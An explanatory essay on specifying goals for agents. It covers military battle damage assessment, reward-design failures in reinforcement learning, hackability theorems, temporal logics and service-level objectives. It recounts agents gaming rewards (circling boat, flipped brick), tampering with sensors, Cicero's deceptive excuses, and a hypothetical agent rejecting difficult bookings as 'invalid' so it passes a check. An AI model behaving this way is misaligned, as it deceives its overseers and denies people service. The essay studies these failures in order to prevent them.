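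Supporters of the concept replied that Mattis had condemned a distorted version. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that the original principles neither required perfect intelligence nor suppressed initiative on the battlefield. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO*, Joint Forces Command had added the two analytical methods itself, over the Air Force's objections. The article also suggests that self-interest played a part, because champions of ground forces saw the concept as a threat to their budgets and influence. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who had opposed the concept since the 1990s, praised Mattis for removing a distraction.

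Some of the replies include claims that no one can check. Shortly before retiring, Deptula told a Pentagon press roundtable that the United States might already have achieved its aims in the Middle East if it had used the approach between 2001 and 2003, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Other airmen argued in *Improvisation Won't Do It* that planners who had begun with the desired outcome in Iraq would have had to think about what came after the invasion. That is plausible, but planners can begin with an outcome and still misjudge how to reach it.

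Evidence from the Gulf War is also inconclusive, even though the concept and its reputation came from that war. GAO had the most complete strike and damage records anyone had assembled, but could not determine whether attacks on strategic targets, such as power stations and government offices, had contributed more to victory than attacks on troops at the front.

The two sides were partly arguing about causal chains of different lengths. An attack on a generator cuts the power to a building through a short, well-understood chain, and an observer can check whether the windows are lit. The chain from a power cut to a government's decision to surrender is much longer. It depends on the choices of people who may react with defiance, and analysts have no agreed way to measure progress along it. Mattis's objections are strong against plans that depend on longer chains, but much weaker against an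 order to keep a reserve from moving until noon, which is a functional goal and also the kind of clear task he wanted.

The Air Force never gave up the effects-based approach. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, about five years after the memorandum, the service was preparing new doctrine in favour of it, and that Deptula maintained US and NATO planners were still using it in practice.

### Who does the assessing

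The people who carry out an attack have useful evidence about it and are sometimes the only witnesses. They also have reasons to believe it worked, since they took the risk, they saw the explosion, and their reputation may depend on the result. A US Air Force targeting guide published by the Federation of American Scientists therefore makes battle damage assessment primarily the job of intelligence staff, and requires operations staff to contribute what they know.

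The A-10 claims show why a second assessor is useful. A pilot who fires at a tank from a distance and sees smoke may honestly report a kill, and another pilot may attack the same wreck an hour later and report a second one. The CIA officials who challenged the total had not flown the missions and had a different kind of evidence.

The Patriot missile, which the US Army used against Iraq's Scud missiles, had a similar history. President George H. W. Bush claimed during the Gulf War that it had stopped 41 out of 42 Scuds. The Army later claimed success rates of more than 80% in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel, but lowered these to 70% and 40% under questioning from Congress, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. Steven Hildreth of the Congressional Research Service said the Army's 1991 data would support a claim of only one destroyed warhead. Part of this gap may come from differences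 in what was counted, because a Patriot could hit a Scud and leave its warhead able to explode on the ground.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a declassified version of the earlier study, concludes that the Defense Department and manufacturers made many overstated or unverifiable claims about their most sophisticated weapons. It also finds that several major targets were damaged less than the department had suggested to Congress.

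Separate assessors also make mistakes. Analysts using satellite photographs could fail to recognize that a tank had been destroyed if it had only a small hole in it, while the pilot might have reported it correctly. Assessors may also share a commander with the unit they are assessing and feel the same pressure to show progress. Schwarzkopf's headquarters repeatedly changed its counting method during the war because commanders doubted the figures, but the total was still far too high.

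The equivalent precaution for an AI agent is to have someone or something else measure the result, particularly if the agent could alter the record used to judge its work. The clinic's manager might ask a receptionist to make trial bookings instead of relying on a success rate the agent calculates from its own log. The receptionist would be slower and test fewer bookings, but would not repeat the agent's mistakes in interpreting the log.

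More independent assessments often take longer. A pilot can report within minutes and an intelligence cell within hours or days. GAO had no part in the campaign and could compare all the surviving evidence, but it published its findings more than five years after the war. That was too late to save crews in 1991 from returning to targets that had already stopped working, though the findings could still improve assessments in the next campaign.

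## Which failures of reward design would a functional goal prevent?

Researchers who train agents in simulation can replay everything the agent did, so their records of failed rewards allow a fairly clean test. For each failure, we can write the functional goal that the designers might have used and ask whether the agent's trick would still have met it. We can also ask whether a better end-state goal would have worked just as well, in which case the functional form has no special advantage.

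### A brick lifted but not held

The block-stacking arm described earlier comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). The simulated arm had 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. An agent rewarded only for a finished stack never learned the task, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers therefore added shaping rewards, which are given for progress towards the goal. In one version, the agent received 0.125 at each step if the fingers were around the brick, 0.25 if the arm had grasped it and 1 if the bricks were stacked.

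The grasping reward used the brick's height as a proxy. The agent earned the reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, because the researchers assumed it could only be that high if the arm was holding it. But at one stage they measured from the wrong point on the brick, and the agent could raise that point by flipping the brick over. An analyst takes a similar risk when inferring from a wrecked generator that a building has no power.

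A functional goal might have been "the arm can carry the brick anywhere within reach for two seconds without dropping it". A flipped brick fails that test. Popov and colleagues also found agents grasping the brick in a way that made stacking impossible, and a goal that required the arm to be able to place the brick would have ruled that out too. Measuring from the correct point would have prevented the flip just as well, but the functional goal doesn't depend on the designer choosing that point. It does take time to check, though, since two seconds of carrying would use more than a quarter of the attempt.

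In a different failure, the agent held the brick and never stacked it, because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The reward was arguably correct, since holding the brick for all 150 steps would earn at most 37.5 (0.25 a step), while agents that stacked reliably averaged over 100. The agent had not found the better behaviour, and rewording the goal would not have helped.

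Designers can easily confuse a bad reward with poor learning. In *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), an agent moves around a small grid with pits in it, and the experimenter can edit the reward for falling into one. When that reward is above about 7.8 points, falling in is the best policy, and agents trained with a reward of 20 learned to do this in all ten runs. At 5 points it is not the best policy, but an under-trained agent still headed for the pit. The researchers at first mistook this for reward hacking, as specification gaming is usually called in reinforcement learning. A functional goal could fix the 20-point case, but the 5-point case needs better training.

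Functional goals can also make learning harder, since an agent may get no reward until it has met the whole goal. Popov and colleagues addressed this by starting some attempts partway through a successful one, with the arm already near the brick or holding it. The agent then learned to stack within a million steps, with a reward only for a finished stack.

### Points for going in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is the original account of the boat that circled for points. OpenAI had assumed that the game's score would reflect finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average 20% higher than human players.

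The goal "the boat has completed the course and crossed the finish line" would have stopped the boat from collecting points instead of finishing, but it is an end-state goal. Adding a duration would not help, because the boat does not have to keep any ability after the race. The improvement comes from rewarding the outcome rather than points collected along the way.

The bicycle is a better case for specifying goals by duration. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It was rewarded for the part of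 each lap that brought it closer to the goal and not penalised for the rest.

This was short-horizon satisfaction repeated on every lap, because the agent was rewarded for real progress that it lost half a lap later. A goal such as "the rider can touch the flag at any time during the next minute" would have given no reward for these laps, but it would also have given the agent no guidance while it was still learning to steer.

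### Rewarding progress only once

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

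F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the agent's reward increases by any rise in potential and decreases by any fall.

Klassen illustrates this with a short row of states leading to a goal worth 100 points, where every step costs 1 point. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so the agent can keep gaining 1 point per round trip forever. If the designer instead makes the potential rise by 3 from each state to the next, a step forward still earns 2 points but a step back costs 4. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without any bonus.

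The same thing happens over longer journeys. When the discounted bonuses for *n* steps are added together, all the potentials in the middle cancel out, which leaves:

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The total depends only on where the agent started and where it is now, so circling earns nothing extra. If γ is less than 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the run continues. Every policy then receives the same total bonus, −Φ(*s*₀), so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

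Potential-based shaping preserves the original goal even if the goal is bad, so adding it to the boat's score would have left circling the lagoon as the best policy. Also, if a run stops at a fixed step, the term γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) remains, so the agent can earn a bonus for being near the goal at that moment, even if it is about to ride past. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero when the run ends. They are more likely to need this correction when a goal has a duration, because the duration often determines when the run ends.

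### Interfering with the measure

An agent can also change what the assessor sees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, developed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, that needs no handwritten reward. A person watches two short clips of the agent and chooses the one that looks closer to the goal, and the system works out a reward that would explain the choices. About 900 such choices taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. But another robot, meant to grasp objects, learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it.

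The evaluators were already looking for a function, a firm grip, so the wording of the goal was not at fault. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. A functional test might also have worked, such as approving only clips in which the object rose with the hand and stayed up for two seconds. Hovering in front of the object would not have been enough to pass this test, because the agent would also have had to fake the movement.

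No wording of the goal can help if the agent corrupts the only signal that shows whether it has met the goal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes two simulated examples. In one, because of a faulty sensor, a legged robot receives a bonus of ten times the contact force when it hits the ground hard enough while moving fast. An agent trained with this bonus did worse on the real task than one trained without it. In the other, a robot arm has to reach a target, but it can tamper with its reward by staying in a particular region. The agent rarely discovered this through random movements, but did so consistently once a target happened to lie inside the region. A required duration would not deter this agent, because it could stay in the region for as long as the goal had to last.

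Some agents find such tricks that no researcher planted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including one of an agent that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game to fake success. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a reward function must be stored somewhere physical, so an agent acting in the real world could in principle alter it.

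*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) retells a well-known thought experiment about a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot might close its cameras, or it might make messes so that it can clean them up. A goal such as "people can use the kitchen throughout the day" would remove the reason for making messes, because each one would interrupt that use. But it would not stop the robot from closing its cameras if they provided the only evidence that the kitchen was usable. To prevent that, someone else would have to check the kitchen.

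### The right result by unwanted means

In another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The functional goal "the robot can get from here to there" would allow this, because functional goals deliberately leave the method open.

Whether sliding counts as a failure depends on why the designers wanted the robot to walk. If they wanted a vehicle, sliding is a problem because it exploited a bug in the simulator and might not work on a real floor. They could address that by specifying a broader function, such as crossing gravel and climbing a step. But if they wanted to study walking, they would have had to specify walking as the goal.

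Dharna and colleagues describe a subtler case from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Meta's agent Cicero was supposed to send only messages that matched its plans, so it generally didn't lie about what it was going to do. When it was about to betray another player, it usually stopped writing to them. If it still needed that player after making an unwelcome move, it often began the next round with an excuse like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". The rule allowed this because it only covered Cicero's plans. A functional goal, such as winning or even keeping an ally for three rounds, wouldn't have prevented the excuse either. Nor would it prevent side effects, such as damage the agent causes while pursuing its goal.

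### Sorting the cases

The table groups the failures by what went wrong.

| Failure | Cases | Would function and duration help? | What designers still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy true but function absent | Flipped brick; circling boat | Yes for the brick, but a better end-state goal is enough for the boat | The right function and a practical test of it |
| True for a moment only | Circling bicycle; robot that makes messes to clean up | Yes, if the agent earns nothing when the function lapses | Guidance during training, such as potential-based bonuses |
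| Reached by unwanted means | Sliding robot; Cicero's excuses | Rarely, because the method is left open | Separate limits on methods |
| Measure interfered with | Hand in front of the camera; faulty force sensor | Only if the test is harder to fake | A measure the agent cannot influence |

Specifying a duration helps most in the second row. It helps little with the boat, and it can give an agent a reason to keep deceiving a sensor for longer. Some of the same rows also cover language-model agents that game coding tests.

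Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases that need a new reward from cases that need changes to an environment with bugs or missing constraints, though the boundary is fuzzy. A functional goal is a new reward, so it is a poor substitute for fixing the simulator that let the robot slide.

### Can any proxy be safe?

A functional goal is still a proxy when an agent is trained on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues studied when a proxy is safe to optimise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compared policies, which are rules, possibly random, for choosing an action in each situation, and called a proxy hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy score while lowering the expected true reward.

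"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot has to clean the same rooms every time, rewarding it for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot then earns more for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer.

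Even the safer proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, fails once the robot can choose at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, while another cleans the attic on five days out of ten and the kitchen every day. The first robot gets a higher average reward, 0.6 compared with 0.5, but the owner gets an average of 0.6 clean rooms a day from the first robot and 1.5 from the second.

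Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same score. To get the ranking right, the designer must already have captured the true goal, and a proxy that scores every policy the same is useless for choosing between them.

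A policy's expected score is a weighted sum. Each combination of situation and action contributes its reward multiplied by how often the policy reaches it, with later visits discounted. An agent can shift these frequencies in many directions by slightly changing its probabilities of choosing each action. Unless every possible shift moves the proxy and the true reward in the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other.

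The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, that there are at least two actions, that every situation is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already do well on the proxy. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies avoids it, because there is then always a useful proxy that is unhackable without ranking everything identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by excluding lists whose visit frequencies all lie on a single line. It also shows that an agent planning with an inaccurate model of its environment has a similar problem, and that even a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety in that case.

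Functional goals usually have a threshold, which can cause this kind of misranking. Suppose the goal is for at least 95% of bookings on the clinic's website to succeed in each period. One way of running the site makes exactly 95% succeed in every period. Another makes 100% succeed in nine periods out of ten and 94% in the tenth. The second averages 99.4%, but an agent trained only to meet the target would prefer the first, because the second misses the target once in ten periods.

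The theorem as stated also doesn't cover the clinic's goal, because that goal includes a duration. Whether bookings have worked "throughout the next 72 hours" depends on past events as well as the current situation. Designers can add a timer and a record of past failures to their description of the situation, but the theorem then applies again, so stating a goal by function and duration does not make it unhackable.

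This is less damaging than it sounds because the definition counts every misranking, however small or hard to find, including good behaviour that the proxy overlooks. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which nobody needs to prevent. It also notes that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking. In experiments by Pan and colleagues with deliberately flawed proxies, hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

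*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less demanding definition, which counts an agent as reward hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it doing worse, by the true reward, than some baseline, such as typical human driving. The clinic's 95% target would pass this test if the agent served patients at least as well as the old system did. A functional target seems more likely to pass than a count of database records, because fewer of the ways to meet it leave patients unable to book. Nobody seems to have tested this by training agents on both kinds of goal.

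Skalse and colleagues are more worried about narrow tasks. A reward for one task omits most of the other things people value, so it will be hackable relative to them. They suggest limiting which policies an agent can use, limiting how hard it optimises, or combining a reward with explicit constraints. A functional goal leaves the means open, so following these suggestions would mean adding limits on the means.

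### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The agent learns some other goal that earned the same reward during training, then pursues it competently in situations where the two goals differ. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an example from the platform game CoinRun. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agents learned to go right instead of looking for the coin.

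In another game from the same account, agents needed keys to open chests and trained in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, although only half were useful. A third agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and trained alongside a red expert that did so. It learned to follow the expert, and later followed a different guide through the wrong order even as its rewards turned negative.

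Rewording the goal would not have helped any of these agents. "The agent has the coin and keeps it for ten seconds" is a functional goal with a duration, but an agent that always went right would have met it in every training level. Agents learn from rewards, and the training rewards would have been the same for both goals.

The training method can affect whether an agent learns the intended goal. Agents are commonly trained on many randomly generated levels to maximise average reward, which lets them neglect rare levels where the coin is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that instead minimises the largest regret across levels, where regret is the gap between what an agent earns in a level and the most it could have earned there. A few levels with a misplaced coin can then matter a great deal. The paper proves that, under its assumptions,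 this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation, while maximising the average does not. In grid-world experiments, regret-based methods were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that minimises the largest regret.

Researchers still know little about how to predict what an agent will learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, partly to see whether training history could predict the results.

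A functional goal could help indirectly because developers can use it to decide what to vary. If the function must hold under any physical conditions, they have reason to put the coin in different places and start the brick at different angles. They can also vary duration by running some simulations of the clinic's website well past the noon check.

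## How can such a goal be written so that a machine can check it?

The clinic manager's goal is that at least 95% of booking requests succeed throughout the next 72 hours. "Throughout" could mean on average, in every hour, or for every patient who tries, so someone has to choose one meaning and write it down exactly before a program can check the goal. Computer scientists do this with temporal logics, formal languages for stating how a system must behave over time. They first used these logics to verify software and hardware, and researchers now also use them to set objectives for agents.

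### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of a system as a sequence of moments. The goal's writer chooses atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the website is up". Operators specify when these statements must be true. "Always *a*" means that *a* is true at every moment from now on, and "eventually *a*" means that *a* is true now or at some later moment. "*a* until *b*" means that *b* is true now or at some later moment, and *a* is true at every moment before then.

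*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from well-known training problems. Balancing a pole on a moving cart is "always up", and driving a car to the top of a hill is "eventually at the goal". Swinging a pendulum upright and keeping it there is "eventually always up". A pendulum that passes through the top and falls down the other side does not satisfy this goal.

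The order to fix the enemy's reserve until friendly forces secure FALON becomes the formula "reserve fixed until FALON secured". The English order leaves open whether FALON must be secured, but "until" in the formula requires it. The formula is therefore false if the attack on FALON fails, even if the unit held the reserve in place the whole time. A variant called "weak until" drops that requirement. It is the fairer test of the unit fixing the reserve, because that unit may have no control over the attack.

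The level that an order specifies becomes part of a proposition, such as "the depot handles at most 400 requests an hour". A duration is harder to express, because linear temporal logic puts moments in sequence but doesn't measure the time between them. To require that something hold for 100 steps, the writer has to join 100 conditions, one for each step.

### Goals to achieve and goals to maintain

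Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anybody builds it, make a similar distinction between achieve goals, which require a condition to become true at some point, and maintain goals, which require it to stay true. Programmers of software agents use the same two terms. An agent normally drops an achieve goal once it reaches it. It keeps a maintain goal and acts again when the condition fails, or earlier if it can predict the failure.

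Putting the database in temporary storage met the achieve goal "Eventually, all records are on the new server." That statement became true before noon, and nothing that happened overnight could make it false. The goal "Always, from noon on, all records are on the new server" would have failed when the hosting company cleared the storage.

That maintain goal still describes an end state, so records in a format that the booking program can't read would satisfy it for years. The manager needs to change "eventually" to "always" so that meeting the goal briefly isn't enough, and "records are on the server" to "patients can book" so that the agent can't meet the goal's wording while missing its purpose. The manager could easily make one change and forget the other.

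### Adding a clock and a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators and works with measured quantities, such as temperature, speed or the share of requests that succeed. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the timed operators over a series of readings. In the notation used here, always₁₋₇₂ (*s* ≥ 0.95) means that the success rate *s* is at least 95% in every hour from the first to the seventy-second. Eventually₁₋₇₂ requires this in at least one of those hours. A timed "until" sets a period in which the ending event must happen.

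An STL formula can also have a robustness score, which measures by how much a run satisfies or violates it. For a simple threshold such as *s* ≥ 0.95, the score is *s* − 0.95, under the rules in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). The score for two conditions is the smaller of their scores if they are joined by "and", or the larger if they are joined by "or".

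"Always" works like an "and" across every moment in an interval, so its score is the lowest at any moment in that interval, and the score for "eventually" is the highest. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives these definitions and the rule that a run satisfies the formula if its score is above zero. A developer can use the score as a training signal, but an agent that maximises it, instead of just keeping it positive, has a reason to go past the target.

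### Three lost hours

Suppose a monitor records the clinic's success rate in each of the 72 hours. Every request succeeds in 69 of them, and every request fails in the other three, which are consecutive. The hourly rates average 69 ÷ 72, or 95.8%, so the service meets a 95% average target despite a three-hour outage.

Suppose a system's hourly success rate, *s*, is 0 in its worst hour and 1 in its best. The system fails the formula always₁₋₇₂ (*s* ≥ 0.95), which requires a rate of at least 0.95 in every hour from 1 to 72. Its robustness score is set by the worst hour and is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, the lowest possible. If "eventually" replaced "always", the system would pass with a score of 1 − 0.95 = +0.05, because only one hour would need to reach 0.95.

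The manager could also choose something in between by averaging over a shorter window and requiring every window to reach 95%. The monitor would calculate a rolling average and apply "always" to it. The table shows the worst window for the three-hour outage and for a restart that takes the service down for an hour at the same time each night. Each causes three hours of downtime in total.

| Length of window | Worst average, three hours together | Worst average, one hour each night |
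|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 95.8% (passes) | 95.8% (passes) |
| 24 hours | 87.5% (fails) | 95.8% (passes) |
| 12 hours | 75% (fails) | 91.7% (fails) |
| 6 hours | 50% (fails) | 83.3% (fails) |
| 1 hour | 0% (fails) | 0% (fails) |

A 24-hour window distinguishes the two and allows the restart, which may be what the clinic wants, since few patients book at three in the morning. Any window shorter than 20 hours rules out the restart as well. The windows also have to overlap. If the monitor used calendar days, only one hour of an outage from 23:00 to 01:00 would fall in each day, and both days would pass at 95.8%. A rolling 24-hour window would include both hours and fail at 91.7%.

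If the windows are very short, a good service can fail the goal by bad luck. Suppose the clinic gets 20 requests an hour and each has a 99% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. One failure leaves the hour at exactly 95%, which still passes, but two failures break the goal. Each hour then has a 98.3% chance of passing, and the chance that all 72 pass is only about 29%. The formula also needs a rule for hours with no requests, which may occur at night.

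Because "always" takes the minimum, the robustness score doesn't reflect how long a failure lasts. One dead hour scores −0.95, and so do 72 dead hours. *LogSTOP* (2025) points out that runs of plainly different quality can get the same score in this way. An agent trained on the score alone would gain nothing by restoring the service after the first dead hour.

Researchers have proposed other scores. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses averages, so the score reflects more than the worst moment. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses time robustness, which measures how far events could shift earlier or later without changing whether the goal is met. That would suit a task that must finish before another unit arrives.

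### Service-level objectives and requests turned away

Software operators had to settle these questions long before AI agents did this work. A service-level objective, the kind of reliability target described earlier, allows for some failure. Google's *Implementing SLOs* calls this allowance the error budget. If the clinic received 1,440 requests over the 72 hours, a 95% target would allow 72 failed requests.

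A budget of this kind is deliberately weaker than "always". The operators may use it up on an upgrade, and because the target is an average, they may use it all in one morning. The budget also counts requests instead of hours, which can change whether the goal is met. If the three hours of downtime fell on a Monday morning and 300 of the 1,440 requests arrived during them, only 79% of requests would have succeeded, although the average of the hourly success rates would still be 95.8%.

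*Meaningful availability* (Ardelean, Hoffmann and Hauer, 2020) proposes a measure that counts events but also accounts for time, and shows it over windows from minutes to months or quarters. The manager could use such a display to see what each window would hide before choosing one.

The measure also has to define which requests count. O'Reilly's *Constructing SLIs to Inform SLOs* gives the usual formula:

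success rate = good events ÷ valid events × 100%

The word "valid" lets engineers exclude requests that should not count against the budget, such as malformed ones. The same chapter advises keeping such exclusions few. They are also an obvious loophole that an agent could use to pass the check.

Suppose the clinic gets 1,000 requests. Of these, 900 are simple and all succeed. The other 100 are difficult, perhaps because the patient needs an interpreter or a double appointment, and only 30 of them succeed. The success rate is 93%, which fails the check. If the agent changes the form so that it rejects all difficult requests as invalid, the rate rises to 100%, because only the 900 simple requests count, but 30 fewer patients get an appointment. Measuring the rate over shorter windows doesn't catch this, because every hour now passes too.

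The manager could count every rejected request as a failure, or use "and" to add a second condition, such as that the site accepts at least 98% of the requests it receives. Here it accepts 90%, so the combined formula fails with a score of −0.08. The extra condition works because the manager thought of this trick, but a list of conditions will usually miss tricks that its writer didn't think of.

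### Rewards without memory

To train an agent on a formula, the developer has to turn it into rewards. The standard kind, a Markov reward, depends on the current situation, and perhaps on the action and its immediate result, but not on anything that happened earlier. Whether the agent meets a goal that applies "throughout the next 72 hours" also depends on what happened earlier in that period.

Two hours are enough to show the problem. Suppose the reward is *u* for an hour when the site is up and *d* for an hour when it is down. Two hours up should count as success, and every other run should count as an equal failure. Then one hour up followed by one hour down must earn the same as two hours down:

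*u* + *d* = 2*d*

So *u* equals *d*, and two hours up earn no more than the failures.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this limit for tasks defined by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of runs. It proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which, when the state records only its position.

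In a smaller example, an agent moves between two situations and should take a different action in each, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum reward, either action must be a best choice in either situation. Taking the same action in both then also earns the maximum, although the designer wanted to rule it out. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward when one exists and reports when none does.

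In practice a simple reward may still be good enough. An agent that earns a point for each hour the site is up will keep it up for all 72 if it can do so reliably. The reward and the "always" goal can lead to different choices when the agent has to take a risk. Suppose the server needs a repair. A planned restart takes the site down for exactly one hour, while a repair on the running system has a 90% chance of causing no downtime and a 10% chance of taking the site down for a day. The restart gives 71 working hours and the live repair gives an average of 69.6, so an agent rewarded by the hour chooses the restart. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying "always" chooses the live repair, because the restart is certain to break the goal. Most managers would prefer the restart, so the "always" goal is not necessarily better, even though a Markov reward can't express it.

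If the manager does want "always", the developer can make the reward depend on past events. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines for this in 2018. A reward machine has a few internal states. Events in the environment move it between them, and each move has a reward attached. The agent chooses its actions based on its own situation and the machine's state, which together contain everything the reward depends on.

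For the clinic, the machine would count good hours from 0 and give the reward on reaching 72. A bad hour would move it permanently to a "failed" state, so it needs 74 states in total. "Reserve fixed until FALON secured" needs only three (waiting, done and failed), however long the attack takes. A goal that ends with an event can therefore be simpler to encode than one that lasts a set time.

A reward that arrives only after 72 good hours gives the agent little guidance early in training. The developer could use the count of good hours as the potential in the potential-based bonuses described earlier, so that the agent earns a small bonus for each good hour and loses those bonuses if the service fails.

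### Why bounded goals are easier to learn

A checker can report that an unbounded "always" goal has failed as soon as it does, but can never confirm that the goal has been met, because it could still fail later. "Eventually" has the opposite problem, since the checker can confirm success when it happens but can never rule it out. With a time limit, the checker can reach a verdict either way by the end of the period. At noon on the first day, the verdict for the clinic is still "unknown", unless something has already gone wrong.

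Yang and colleagues proved that a similar distinction determines which goals an agent can learn with a guarantee. The guarantee is that, in any environment, the agent will very probably find a policy close to the best after a reasonable number of attempts. A learning algorithm with this guarantee exists for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the formula is true.

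The argument starts with an agent that can choose between two actions. One has a small chance *p* of leading to a good state that lasts forever, and the other has the same chance of leading to a bad one. Otherwise nothing happens. Until the agent has seen one of these rare outcomes, it can only guess which action is which. To be 90% sure of ending up with a nearly best policy, it needs at least about 160 attempts if *p* is 1%, and about 1,600 if *p* is 0.1%. Since *p* could be even smaller, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every environment.

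A time limit removes the difficulty because an event too rare to show up in training is also unlikely to happen before the deadline. If the clinic's server has a certain fault once in a million hours on average, the agent may never encounter it in training. The fault is practically certain to happen eventually if the goal has no time limit, but the chance of it happening within 72 hours is less than one in 10,000, so ignoring it hardly affects the result.

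This favours goals with a fixed time limit. An order that runs until an event has no such limit, so the guarantee is lost. The manager could restore it by adding a maximum duration, such as "until the close of the first full week on the new server, and for no more than 30 days". The limit has to be part of the goal, because a developer who stops training after 30 days but leaves the goal open-ended gets no such guarantee.

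The theorem is about the worst case. Algorithms learn open-ended goals in many environments, and Yang and colleagues note that guarantees are possible when the designer knows more about the environment, such as the smallest probability of any move between states. But such a guarantee covers only the formula, so an agent could quickly and reliably learn to satisfy it while turning away every patient who needs an interpreter.

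### From sentences to formulas

Few clinic managers can write temporal logic, so a person or program has to translate their instructions. Language models have become fairly good at this. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly translated 91% of commands to a robot that handles objects and takes photos, and 97% of commands to a rover in a mine. It scored 74% on a test with more deeply nested formulas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored within three percentage points of it on all three tests.

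Schön and colleagues also built a much smaller translator that can run on a robot without a network connection. It answers a series of multiple-choice questions about the command instead of writing out a formula, so its output is always grammatical. It scored 80%, 95% and 66% on the same tests.

Correct syntax is weak evidence that a formula has the right meaning. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of a translator's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% were equivalent to what the sentence meant. A computer can reject a malformed formula at once, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning will pass that test, and the checker will then enforce the wrong goal.

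Translating into STL seems to be harder than translating into LTL, since the translator also has to get numbers right. "Within half an hour" has to become 1,800 seconds, and 10,000 feet may have to become 3,048 metres. Ye and colleagues trained a small model to call a calculator for such steps. On their own test, which often requires these calculations, it got 51% of formulas right in English and 47% in Chinese. A separate version, trained to write the formula without a calculator, got 81% on an older and simpler test. On about 200 requirements that people had written by hand, the model with the calculator got 54%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 53%. Newer models may do better, but a translator that is wrong nearly half the time needs somebody to check its formulas.

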